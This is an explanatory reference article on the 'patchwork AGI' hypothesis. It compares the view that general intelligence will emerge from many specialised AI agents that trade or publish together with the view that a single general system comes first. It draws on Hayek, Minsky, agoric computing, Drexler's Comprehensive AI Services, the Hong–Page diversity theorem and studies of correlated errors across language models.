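# General intelligence from many specialised AI agents that trade and do research together

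## What the claim says and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do any task humans routinely do. Most people who write about AGI picture a single system that one company trains and tests, and that improves until it can do all of these tasks. Some researchers instead expect general ability to appear first in a group of AI systems, each good at a few things, that buy and sell work among themselves or publish results and check one another's. The group could then do what people do, although no single system in it could do all of those tasks.

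Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). The idea goes back at least to Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which is about economic planning rather than machines. Since then, people have proposed several versions of it, some nearly trivial and one very ambitious.

### Models, agents and specialists

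A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue any text it receives. This ability is enough for it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps. It uses a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, observes the result, and uses that result to choose its next step. Most current agents run on a language model, called the backbone model. The scaffolding is the set of instructions, tools and control program that turns this model into an agent.

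A specialist is an agent that does one kind of task well and falls short of AGI. Its narrowness can come from the training of its backbone model or from its scaffolding. Tomašev and colleagues point out that scaffolding for a field usually has that field's knowledge and habits of reasoning built in, which can make the agent worse at everything else. Two agents with the same backbone may therefore have quite different skills.

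This makes it harder to say what counts as a population. A hundred agents might all run on the same backbone model. If that model, with a full set of tools, could already do every human task, the agents would be one general system in different roles. The population view is interesting only if the backbone alone can't do every task and the differences between agents make up for what it lacks.

### One system, a pipeline, or an ecology

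A single general system can do every kind of task itself. It may use a calculator or a database, as people do, but its breadth of ability doesn't come from those tools.

In a pipeline, several agents divide the work according to a plan that someone designed. An orchestrator, which can be an agent or a program, splits the task and assigns the parts. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of four agents producing a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C pulls the revenue and income figures out of the filings, agent D writes and runs code to find the trends, and A assembles the report.

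An ecology of agents could produce the same report without any agent in A's position. Agent C would parse filings because other agents pay for parsed filings, and would stop if they stopped paying. The system is a pipeline if a designer gave C its job, and an ecology if C has that job because of how its dealings with other agents have gone.

The word "ecology" entered this literature with *The Ecology of Computation*, a 1988 volume edited by Bernardo Huberman. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler contributed to it, and in *Comparative Ecology* (1988) they define an ecosystem as "any set of evolving, interacting entities operating within a framework of rules". They add the condition that the entities must respond to each other. A thousand agents that improve separately against a fixed test are evolving but don't form an ecosystem, because the selection pressure on each agent never changes with what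 the others do.

Real arrangements will mostly mix trade with central direction. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets are so efficient, since firms run on instructions and hardly use prices internally. His answer was that every market transaction has costs, because the parties have to find each other, haggle, keep accounts and decide whom to trust. Miller and Drexler's companion paper, *Markets and Computation* (1988), applies this argument to software. They expected that for small pieces of work the accounting would cost more than it saved, so small programs would band together into centrally directed "firms", which would trade with each other. In present terms, the traders in an ecology may well be pipelines.

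### Trading and scientific ecologies

In a trading ecology, agents earn money by doing what others want, and spend it on the work, data or computer time they need. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, set out a simple version that takes in most earlier designs. There is one job, and the right to work on it passes from agent to agent. At each step every agent looks at the state of the job and makes a bid, which cannot exceed its wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous holder, does its piece of work, and keeps whatever reward the outside world gives for that piece. Then comes the next auction, whose winner pays it in turn. Over one turn, then,

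gain = outside reward + next agent's bid − own bid.

Suppose an agent pays 4 units for a half-finished report, adds a chart that earns nothing from outside, and sells the report for 6. It gains 2 units because the next agent values the report more with the chart. An agent that makes the job worse will tend to sell for less than it paid, so its wealth falls and it has to bid less. Some designs remove a bankrupt agent and add a mutated replacement with a little starting money.

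Miller and Drexler imagine a case that shows what prices might add to a sensible fixed rule. An urgent theorem prover and a less urgent simulation of fluid flow both want to run on a network with one large machine and one smaller one. Both programs prefer the large machine, but its special hardware helps the simulation enormously, while the theorem prover would run nearly as well on the smaller one. A scheduler that goes by urgency gives the large machine to the theorem prover. If the programs have to pay for the machines instead, the simulation offers almost nothing for the smaller one, which becomes cheap enough that the theorem prover takes it. This produces the better allocation without anyone comparing the two programs' needs.

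In a scientific ecology, agents publish results for all the others to read and build on. Reviewers judge whether a result is sound, and other agents try to replicate it by reaching the same result independently. Credit goes to whoever published first (scientists call this priority), and a good record attracts collaborators and resources. Kornfeld and Hewitt (1981), in *The Scientific Community Metaphor*, proposed research communities as a model for problem-solving programs. They attributed the success of science to concurrency (many lines of work going on at once) and pluralism, and developed a programming language to imitate some of this behaviour.

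A population that already had prices would still need a second system, partly because knowledge is hard to sell. Once a buyer has a piece of knowledge, it can spread further without earning its discoverer anything, so the reward for discovering things shrinks. Miller and Drexler proposed that programs sell services based on their knowledge and keep the knowledge itself private, at least for a time. Priority instead rewards the discoverer for giving the knowledge away. Keeping knowledge private means others have to rediscover it. Miller and Drexler suspected that commercial programmers rebuilt systems from scratch more often than academic programmers did, because academics gained reputation from useful software that others could build on. Open publication needs reviewers, who gain little from the work unless the community arranges to reward them.

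### What "jointly general" could mean

The claim that a group of specialists is generally intelligent could mean any of three things, here called coverage, composition and skill acquisition. The division is this reference's own.

Coverage means that for each kind of task, the group has at least one member who can do it. A town with a plumber, a dentist, a solicitor and a translator has coverage of those four trades, even if the four never meet. Residents only need a directory to find the right person for each job.

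Composition means that members combine to do tasks that none could do alone. The usual example is the pencil, which Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh take from a 1958 parable by Leonard Read. No single person could make a pencil from scratch, yet the market produces them in vast numbers. Loggers, miners and paint makers each do a part, most of them without thinking about pencils.

Skill acquisition means that the group learns to do tasks that no member was built to do. For example, a town may have nobody who can install a heat pump. Residents begin to want them, and the first few jobs go badly. The plumber learns some electrical work, an electrician learns some plumbing, and one of them takes an apprentice. A few years later the town has a new trade, although nobody planned it.

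Let T be the set of tasks that humans routinely perform, and let S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on be the sets of tasks that each member of the group can do alone. Coverage holds if every task in T belongs to at least one of the S sets. Composition concerns the tasks in T that belong to none of them. The group must work out how to split such a task into parts that its members can do, and then combine the results. Under skill acquisition, the S sets grow, or new ones appear, because of what happens inside the group.

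Coverage is the weakest claim, because it doesn't require the group to have any ability that its members lack. Anyone who accepts that narrow systems can do narrow jobs already accepts most of it, and the remaining question is whether there are enough specialists to cover every task. It is also weak because the things people routinely do change from decade to decade, so a group that covers every task today will have gaps later unless somebody keeps adding specialists. A group with coverage alone needs a ready-made specialist for every task, which takes a great deal of building. Composition matters to the population view largely because it would let a modest number of specialists handle a much larger number of tasks.

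The strongest claim is that the group can acquire new skills. To do this, it must notice that something is missing, try things out, and keep what works. Keeping what works requires solving credit assignment, which means working out which earlier steps deserve credit for the final reward. This claim is also the closest to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, since we tend to be more impressed by someone who can pick up a new trade than by someone who already knows many.

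Coverage, composition and skill acquisition also require different evidence. A list of members and their test scores can show coverage. Showing composition requires a task that every member fails alone but the group completes. Showing skill acquisition requires a record over time that the group developed the new ability itself, rather than human engineers noticing the gap and building the missing specialist.

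### From Hayek to patchwork AGI

Hayek wrote his 1945 essay in answer to Oskar Lange, an economist who had defended a form of socialist planning. Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about particular circumstances, such as which ship has an empty hold this week, which machine stands idle, or who has surplus stock. Each person has only a little of this knowledge. People cannot simply report it to a planning board, because the board would have to work from statistics, which lump together things whose differences matter to the decision. So the person on the spot should decide, but that person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which they can learn from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tin users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

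Hayek added a mechanism by which a group can act on more knowledge than any member has. He also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, although someone still has to choose the experts. Later enthusiasts tend to overlook this concession, which means his essay supports trading ecologies more than scientific ones. His argument is also about people, who cannot copy what they know into a colleague's head, while software can often do something close to that. Proponents of the population view therefore still have to show that knowledge would stay dispersed among AI agents as it does among shippers and tin buyers.

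Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, applied the idea to a single mind. In the prologue to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposes that a mind consists of many small processes, each mindless by itself. When you carry a cup of tea across a room, some processes grip the cup, others keep it level, and others move your legs, and none requires any understanding of what the others do. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to a robot that Minsky and Seymour Papert built at MIT to copy structures made of children's blocks. No method worked well by itself, even for seeing the blocks. The prevailing opinion had been closer to Allen Newell's, who wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality" that carries one context wherever it goes.

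Minsky suggested that general ability might not need any general part. But his "agents" are about the size of a subroutine, far simpler than the agents defined above. Singh warns against picturing them as people in a community, since people are general-purpose and Minsky's agents are not. Singh also notes that few researchers have tried to implement much of the theory. Because the theory describes one mind, people who expect a single general system can also cite it, since such a system might well be made up of many simple agents.

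In 1988, Miller and Drexler applied Hayek's account of prices to software. They called their proposal agoric, after the Greek *agora*, a marketplace. In an agoric system, the owners of storage and processor time charge programs for using them. The programs pass these costs on to their customers and may add a royalty. A program only has to sell its output for more than its inputs cost. If prices reflect demand in the rest of the system, a program that does this adds value even though it has no information about the system as a whole.

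They also argued that the market would itself become intelligent in a sense. We can judge a person's intelligence by the range of goals they can achieve, and how quickly and efficiently they do so. We can apply the same measure to a society, which may have no goals of its own but can achieve goals that others set for it. *Comparative Ecology* imagines a sealed box with a window through which we pass problems and rewards. A box of algae and fish would solve very few problems, one holding a clever person would solve more, and one holding an industrial civilisation would solve vastly more.

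It is a good argument that a group can be more capable than its members. It proves less about AI, because the people in the civilisation in the box are each generally intelligent, and Miller and Drexler's market included human programmers who wrote the programs and collected the royalties. Miller and Drexler also had no working system. They explained that accounting overhead outweighs the benefit in small systems, and that the software of the time was still manageable without markets.

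The computer scientist Eric Baum built a program made of agents that trade, called the "Hayek Machine". Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reports that it learned to solve block-stacking puzzles more complex than any earlier learning program had managed. This was the first small-scale evidence that some of the learning could come from the market itself. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) again has agents bid for the right to act, pay one another and accumulate wealth.

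Drexler returned to the subject in 2019 with a model he called Comprehensive AI Services, in which superintelligent ability is more likely to come from coordinating many task-bounded services than from one agent. That made the idea a forecast about advanced AI, which it had not been for Hayek or Minsky. Tomašev and colleagues published the patchwork hypothesis in December 2025 and revised their paper in May 2026. They added the claim that AGI may appear in a network before it appears in any one system, and worked out what this would mean for safety. Their patchwork can be a market or a network under an orchestrator, and in a weaker sense it can include people who do narrow jobs for the agents. The hypothesis could therefore come true through a very good pipeline, even if no ecology of agents ever achieved much.

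## The case that general intelligence will arise from many specialised agents

With a fixed collection of narrow programs, there will always be tasks that nobody has built a program for. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that building programs is itself a task, and one that AI systems can increasingly do. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, is general because AI systems in it can build programs for new tasks.

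Drexler defines a service as a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a letter or choosing the data to train a new translator. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that definition, a pool of AI systems that could supply any new service on request would be generally intelligent, even if each system did only one kind of job.

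This definition depends on separating learning from competence. We might call someone intelligent because she learns quickly, as a child does, or because she is already an expert. In people the two go together, but AI developers routinely train a system and then release a fixed version that does its job without learning more. The ability to learn can therefore remain in the development process while the released systems stay narrow.

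### How services could build new services

Suppose a hospital wants a program to read a kind of scan that no existing program can read. In Drexler's scheme, several services would build it between them:

1. One service asks the hospital what the program is for and which mistakes would matter most, and turns the answers into a specification.
2. A design service proposes ways to build it, starting from existing parts such as networks that read similar scans.
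3. Training services gather examples, train several candidates and score them against the specification.
4. Testing services look for failures, some of them by competing to break the candidates.
5. The hospital uses the finished reader, which doesn't change as it works. A monitoring service collects its mistakes, and the development services use them to produce an upgraded version.

The new reader joins the pool, and later projects can use it as a part. The services that designed, trained and tested it are themselves products of AI research, so better training methods improve these services, which then speed up the search for still better methods. The whole pool can improve this way without any program having to rewrite itself, much as a research field does today when its members use one another's tools.

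Drexler argues that the loop could reach every task. If advances in AI gradually automate all human tasks, they will also automate the parts of AI research that people still do, since those are human tasks too. The assumption is a large one, but anyone who expects AGI has more or less accepted it, so the dispute is then about the form in which general ability arrives. Drexler thinks it arrives first as a research process. Before an agent could improve itself until it was superhuman at everything, somebody would need AI that was very good at developing AI. Its owners could use that AI to develop ordinary products straight away, and would have little reason to confine it to one agent.

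Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a surface and each service as a tile on it. A gap between tiles is a task that no service can do yet. A slower layer of systems beneath the tiles can train a service to fill a gap, and a still slower and costlier layer beneath that researches new kinds of system. A program could match tasks to services by representing both as long lists of numbers, with similar ones close together, and looking up the service nearest to each task. When he wrote, search methods could already find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million such lists in milliseconds.

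Drexler expects the tiles to stay small because knowledge comes in clusters. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations have little to do with one another day to day, and the manager of a chemical plant needs only a limited part of each. A single system that did all of these jobs would have to divide the work internally in the same way. He cites a 2017 translation network with thousands of small sub-networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of language during training without anyone assigning them. But the developers trained the sub-networks together as one system, so the example supports a single general system about as well as it supports Drexler's view.

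Later developments have weakened this part of Drexler's case more than any other. In 2019 the networks that recognised faces were separate from those that classified other images, and he found it hard to imagine what generalisation by one system across all human knowledge could mean. It is much easier to imagine now that a single language model can translate, write code and answer legal questions. But the research loop would still run with larger tiles than he expected, even if each covered half a profession, as long as development was separable from use.

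The loop also doesn't need an ecology of agents. One company could own every service and decide which ones to build. Drexler gives good reasons to think that a pool of limited systems could be general, but hardly any to think that trade or publication would organise it. He claims that such a pool would come before a general agent, but he still expects somebody to build a general agent eventually unless others prevent it, since good development services would make that easier.

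### The patchwork argument

Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the agents that companies already sell. They begin with the unevenness of AI skills. The same model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. They also cite METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that models can complete about half the time, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. For most models, the limit was under three hours. These figures date quickly. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about as far as its test tasks can measure. But the argument depends on unevenness, and a model that can complete much longer tasks can still be uneven.

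The next premise is that tools, like scaffolding, make agents differ more in what they can do. For example, one agent has access to a company's records and another can run code. A task that needs more memory than one agent has, or data it can't access, may be easy for another.

A frontier model is an expensive way to do most jobs, so firms often buy a cheaper model that is good enough, which sustains demand for specialised models. Tomašev and colleagues expect custom models to stay slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall a long way, and the rest of their argument depends heavily on whether they are right.

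The argument also depends on common standards, because specialised agents can combine their abilities only if they can find and communicate with each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, is a standard way of connecting a model to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google Cloud published in 2025, is a standard for messages between agents. With such standards, an agent can discover what another offers and hand it work without an engineer writing a connection for that pair. Coase's point about transaction costs applies here too. If hiring an agent remains difficult, the network stays sparse and general ability comes late or not at all. If hiring becomes almost effortless, Tomašev and colleagues think adoption could outrun the safety measures meant to go with it. They also note that electricity and information technology at first depressed measured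 productivity while firms reorganised around them, so a slow start would be weak evidence about the eventual size of the effect.

The last premise is that a network's abilities could grow either gradually, as it accumulates skills, or almost overnight, if somebody introduces a better orchestrator. Suppose a network already has every skill needed for a job with five hand-offs, and each hand-off succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the hand-offs succeed or fail independently, the whole job succeeds about a third of the time. An orchestrator that raised the success rate of each hand-off to 95 per cent would raise the success rate of the job to 77 per cent. It would do this for every job of that length at once, even though no specialist had improved.

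Tomašev and colleagues write that agents may not need an orchestrator, since they could borrow or buy skills from one another, but they say much less about how this would work. The sudden version is currently better supported because it requires only a better program for assigning work.

### What the financial report shows

In the financial report example, agent A plans and writes, B searches, C parses filings and D runs code. If none of the four could have produced the report alone, this is composition. It isn't coverage, since no member does the job the client asked for. It isn't skill acquisition either, because after a hundred reports the four agents have the same skills as before. If companies began to file their accounts in a format that C couldn't read, the group would fail until somebody supplied another parser. In Drexler's research loop, that failure would serve as a request for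 a new service, and the loop would supply the parser. The loop therefore complements the patchwork argument, which explains how existing skills combine, by explaining where missing ones come from.

The example is weakest in its condition that none of the four agents could have produced the report alone. B contributes a search tool and D a code interpreter. If A had both of these and a document parser, it could attempt the whole report itself. The example then describes a way of organising software, and a single agent might do as well. The division of labour would be harder to replace if B held a subscription that it could not lawfully share, or if C had learned from thousands of confidential filings, because nobody could simply add either to A. Hayek's shippers had knowledge that was similarly hard to transfer, and the strongest version of the patchwork argument would rely on such cases more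 than Tomašev and colleagues do.

### Whether a varied group beats a group of the best

Composition lets a group do more kinds of job. Some also argue that a varied group can do one job better than a group of the best individuals. The usual source for this argument is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which offers a simulation and a theorem. Page's intuition, reported in University of Michigan News' *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, is that the best solvers may all think about a problem in the same way and so add little to one another.

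The theorem concerns a finite set of possible answers, each with a value. A problem solver is a rule that takes an answer and returns either the same answer or a better one. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, spells out ten assumptions, several of which Hong and Page left implicit. The main ones are these:

- Everyone agrees on the values, no two answers have the same value, and one answer is best.
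- A solver never makes an answer worse, and applying the same solver twice achieves nothing extra.
- Every solver fails from at least one starting point.
- For every answer except the best, some solver in the pool can improve it.
- One solver has the highest average score.
- Members of a group take turns until none of them can improve the answer.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of each solver.

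Romaniega gives a small example with four answers and three solvers.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 returns | Solver 2 returns | Solver 3 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Solver 1 scores an average of 0.75 across the four starting points, and the other two solvers each average about 0.69. But ten copies of Solver 1 starting from a all stop at b. If Solver 2 joins, the group moves from a to b, c and then d, and it also reaches d from every other starting point. Adding Solver 3 to Solver 1 doesn't help, because Solver 3 gets stuck wherever Solver 1 does. The group needs a solver that can make progress exactly where the others can't, not just one that is different, and Romaniega argues that being able to make that progress is a kind of ability.

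Hong and Page prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ solvers drawn at random do better together than the N₁ best individuals out of N drawn at random. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) uses a die to show how simple this result is. Each face stands for one kind of solver, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group with all six kinds, which by assumption always finds the best answer. The fifty best solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of number 1. Together they do no better than one copy, which sometimes fails, so the random group does better. Thompson concludes that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, and that it has no bearing on hiring, since an employer can't hire multiple copies of the same applicant.

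She also found that the theorem is false unless different answers have different values, a condition Hong and Page had left out. Defenders accepted the condition as an easy repair. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and says that she fails to appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. That may be a fair defence of the theorem, but its conclusion is still close to its assumptions.

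The objection about clones is much weaker for AI agents, because software can be copied without limit. Other assumptions fit less well, since a language model can make a good answer worse, and its output usually involves some chance, so a second attempt may differ from the first. The most important assumption is that some agent in the pool can always improve on a wrong answer. This fails if all the models share a mistake, and the group will then agree on the wrong answer.

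The simulation needs weaker assumptions. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). Each landscape was a ring of 2,000 points with random heights from 1 to 100. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which it tried in a fixed order, moving whenever a step led to a higher point and stopping when none did. Nine solvers drawn at random, working in relay, reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for the nine that had scored best individually. The random group did better on 97.6 per cent of 1,000 landscapes.

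Thompson got a similar result from her own version but attributed it to randomness. When she chose groups to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random group. Grim and colleagues replied that the measure was flawed because it counts two solvers as different when they use the same steps in another order. When they chose groups to include as many different step lengths as possible, without any randomness, those groups clearly beat the random ones. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer, 2019) defends the same reading. I think the defenders have the stronger argument on this point, because a group with more distinct methods has fewer places to get stuck.

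The result reverses on other kinds of problem. On a random landscape the best solvers are merely lucky, and the step lengths that win on one landscape are no guide to which will win on the next. Grim and colleagues therefore made neighbouring points similar in height, so that skill carries over from one landscape to another, as real expertise does. Once the landscape was smooth enough, the group of best performers won, though only narrowly (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). When they allowed more step lengths, the random groups did better again. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, finds that these models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

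Hong and Page's work still establishes the modest point that choosing the best individuals is not always the right way to form a group. In comments on this literature, Mayo-Wilson compares the choice to picking a relay team, where taking the fastest runners seems obviously right. For a population of AI agents, Hong and Page's work gives a reason to look at where each agent gets stuck, which people can measure.

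### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

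Random picking is too easy a comparison, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one, which accounts for how often other models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong, are both wrong on 5, and give the same wrong answer on 3 of those. Kim and colleagues' measure divides the 3 by the 5 questions both models got wrong, which gives 60 per cent agreement. The newer measure divides by all 35 questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives about 9 per cent. The lower figure is more relevant for agents that check one another's work, since a checker is useful whenever it is right and the other agent is wrong.

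Checking is less reliable when models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and found that each judge was too generous to models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Confidence is also a weak safeguard. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both gave it with high confidence. The sample was small, not every comparison was statistically significant, and some of the questions may have been faulty.

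A test of Colombian law shows most clearly what a group of models might gain and lose. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, though some of that is probably luck, since 15 independent guessers on a four-option test would include a correct answer almost 99 per cent of the time. Still, a majority vote can't pick out a right answer that only a few models give. Hong and Page's solvers recognise a better answer whenever they see one, but a group of models often can't without an outside check, such as running the code or looking up the statute.

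All of these tests examined models without the private data and special tools that a patchwork would rely on. Agents B and D in the financial report can divide the work even if they share every misconception about accounting, because they only need different skills to do so. Checking each other's work requires them to make different errors. If C misreads a figure, A may find the misreading plausible because it runs on the same backbone model. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, since copies are easier to coordinate, but copies are also worse at catching each other's mistakes.

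### Networks that hire people

A network of agents can bring in different skills and different errors by hiring people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this could make their hypothesis trivial, since a network that can call on humans for anything difficult can do what humans do. They count a network that hires people as a patchwork AGI "in a weaker sense", but only if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work, and hire people just for narrow expert jobs or physical tasks.

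Their own description of a mature agent economy is hard to reconcile with this. They write that the main human role would be "orchestration and verification", which is most of what the weaker sense assigns to the agents. Drexler similarly expects people to move from building systems to describing tasks and judging results. Such an economy might be very productive, but by the stricter test its general ability would still come partly from humans.

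If AGI means being able to do any task that people routinely do, a network of agents that hires an electrician to rewire a house has not shown that it can rewire houses. The same is true of a single general system that hires the electrician, so this doesn't favour either kind of system. Both should be tested on the same list of tasks, whether or not that list includes manual work.

Narrow expert jobs are harder to judge, because a person hired for one can still use their general intelligence. Suppose the network hires an accountant to confirm one figure, and she notices, without being asked to check, that the filing belongs to a different company with a similar name. The network's records would show only a small payment for a small task, although she had saved the whole report. One could test for this by giving the accountant's instructions to a narrow program and seeing whether the reports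 get worse. If they do, the network was depending on her general intelligence.

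## The case that one general system comes first

People who expect a single general system have their own ideal of intelligence, a learner that can acquire any other learner's skills. If somebody built one, it could learn whatever a specialist knew and would then have no reason to hire that specialist. A population of specialists would therefore be only a stage on the way to the single system.

Some mathematics supports the idea. Suppose N programs each predict the next symbol in a sequence by giving a probability to every possible symbol. A mixture predicts with a weighted average of their probabilities, starting from equal weights and shifting weight towards the programs that predict well. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that actually came next suffers log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, and its total surprise measures how badly it has done. For every sequence,

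surprise of the mixture ≤ surprise of the best program + log₂ N.

This holds because the mixture gives the whole sequence at least 1/N of the probability that the best program gives it. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most log₂ N bits more than the best program's, however long the sequence is. For a million programs, that is about 20 bits. One predictor can therefore nearly match the best of a million specialists on any subject, even if no one knows beforehand which specialist is best.

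Solomonoff induction is a mixture of this kind over all the predictors that a computer could run, and AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses such a mixture to choose its actions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence. They note that no computer can run it exactly, and that a specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of tasks, although AIXI would outperform it once the set was broad enough.

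The inequality supports the single-system view less than it seems to. The mixture has the abilities of a population because it contains one, and it has to run all million programs. Its weights move towards successful programs, much as wealth moves towards successful bidders in a trading ecology. For one system to replace a population, the skills have to overlap enough that one network can learn them all with fewer resources than learning each separately would take.

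### Training one network on everything

Developers train a network end to end when they adjust all of its parts together to reduce the error in the final result. If the chart in the four agents' financial report is wrong because agent C misread a footnote, agent A can send the figures back, but C will probably misread the next footnote of that kind too. If the four agents were parts of one network in training, the error in the chart would lead to a small correction in every connection that contributed to it, including the ones that read footnotes. Skills could also transfer between tasks. If the network learned from company filings that brackets round a number mean a loss, it could use this when it drew charts.

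Richard Ngo argues against Drexler's services model in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). People reuse most of the same mental faculties across tasks, he says, so if many services need the same faculties, combining them in one system is more efficient. Such a system might also pick up new tasks as quickly as a person does, while a pool of services would have to keep training. Ngo adds that end-to-end training already beats systems whose parts people have specified, because people don't understand the best ways of thinking in enough detail to design them.

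Drexler doubts that broad ability is a single long task. Organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few direct links, so he sees little sense in training them as if they were one. A modular system also gets some transfer between tasks, because a component shared by several services carries what it learned in one task over to the others. One reader of his report suggested that a language service supplying a phone keyboard, a translator and a text classifier could go further by using corrections from all three to improve the representation they share. But the more corrections flow between services, the more the collection resembles one network, and the harder it is for people to tell what each part is doing.

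People could measure how much distant skills have in common. One proposal is to connect the inner layers of two networks, say one that plays a Mario game and one that translates Greek, train both, and see whether the connections grow strong. For much office work, there is already a rough answer from language models, and it favours Ngo's view. In 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had considerably weakened his argument that an all-purpose system would be more complex than a set of services, though he did not think they had settled the matter. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but found that general models were easy to adapt to narrow roles.

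Another of Drexler's critics makes the argument more carefully. For any task, with enough data, model size and computation, a network trained end to end will beat an assembly of separate parts, at least on cases like those it was trained on. With less, the assembly does better, and the network needs more of these inputs for harder tasks. As all three grow, single networks take over jobs from assemblies, which move on to harder ones.

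This is probably the most defensible form of the argument, but it doesn't imply that a single general system comes first. If assemblies are always ahead on the hardest tasks, the first system to complete every human task on the list would be an assembly, and a single network would catch up later. The same critic expected services to arrive before a unified AGI.

End-to-end training also requires many examples of final results. A developer can collect thousands of scans labelled with the correct diagnosis, but nobody has thousands of completed twenty-year drug programmes. For work that takes that long, developers have to train on shorter pieces and hope that the skills carry over.

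### What the parts can tell one another

Agents usually communicate in text, which carries much less information than a network passes between its own layers. A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can convey at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. Inside the model, each layer passes the next a list of numbers for each token. If the list has 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds 128,000 bits, over 7,000 times as much. These are round figures for a large model, and much of the list may be redundant, which would make the real gap smaller. Still, an agent that reads a contract and reports that clause 9 looks risky leaves out nearly all the information that led it to that conclusion.

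Some proponents of a single system conclude that it is a mistake to think of AI as an economy. People trade, they argue, because they can't share their knowledge directly. Learning is slow, explanations lose detail, and a lawyer working on a case can't practise medicine at the same time. Each economic institution makes up for some such limit. Prices convey information that would otherwise stay dispersed, and people use contracts because they can't inspect each other's commitments. An AI system that had mastered contract law could copy the relevant weights, the numbers a network learns in training, to another system. On this view, the parts of an AGI would have no more reason to trade than the two halves of a brain do.

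This argument challenges Hayek's assumption that knowledge stays dispersed, which is the weakest part of his case when applied to software. But copying is harder than the argument implies. Someone has to adapt a skill to the network receiving it and check that it brings nothing harmful with it, as with code from another project. Copying text is simpler, but the receiving model can read only a limited amount at once. Current models also can't reliably keep learning new skills as they work, and Genewein and colleagues count such continual learning among the field's large open problems.

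Agents may also stay separate because their owners want them to, as with the confidential filings that might set agent C apart. Proponents of the single system reply that each job requires little knowledge specific to it. Most people become competent at a job within three years, and much of what they learn in that time is general professional skill, which an AGI would already have. That may well be true, but even a little confidential information, such as a one-page price list, can be enough to keep two agents separate.

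Even a mind that could see all of its parts would have to decide which part got the faster machine. In Miller and Drexler's example of the theorem prover and the fluid simulation, a central scheduler with full information about how much each program gained from each machine would still have to work out the allocation. It would have to do this for millions of programs at a time, and prices might be an efficient way to do it, even inside one company's system. Some people also reply that the brain's parts pursue different ends, so it would be surprising if nothing like trade went on there, though neither side has offered much evidence from neuroscience.

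Agents can exchange more than text, so bandwidth doesn't favour a single system over every kind of population. Genewein and colleagues note that copies of one model can pool what they learn by averaging the adjustments that each would make to its weights. Drexler expected services to exchange lists of numbers as well. But these lists are useful only to networks that use the same format, which in practice usually means networks trained together or copied from one another. This is a problem for the population view, because agents with different backbones are better at checking one another but mostly have to communicate in text.

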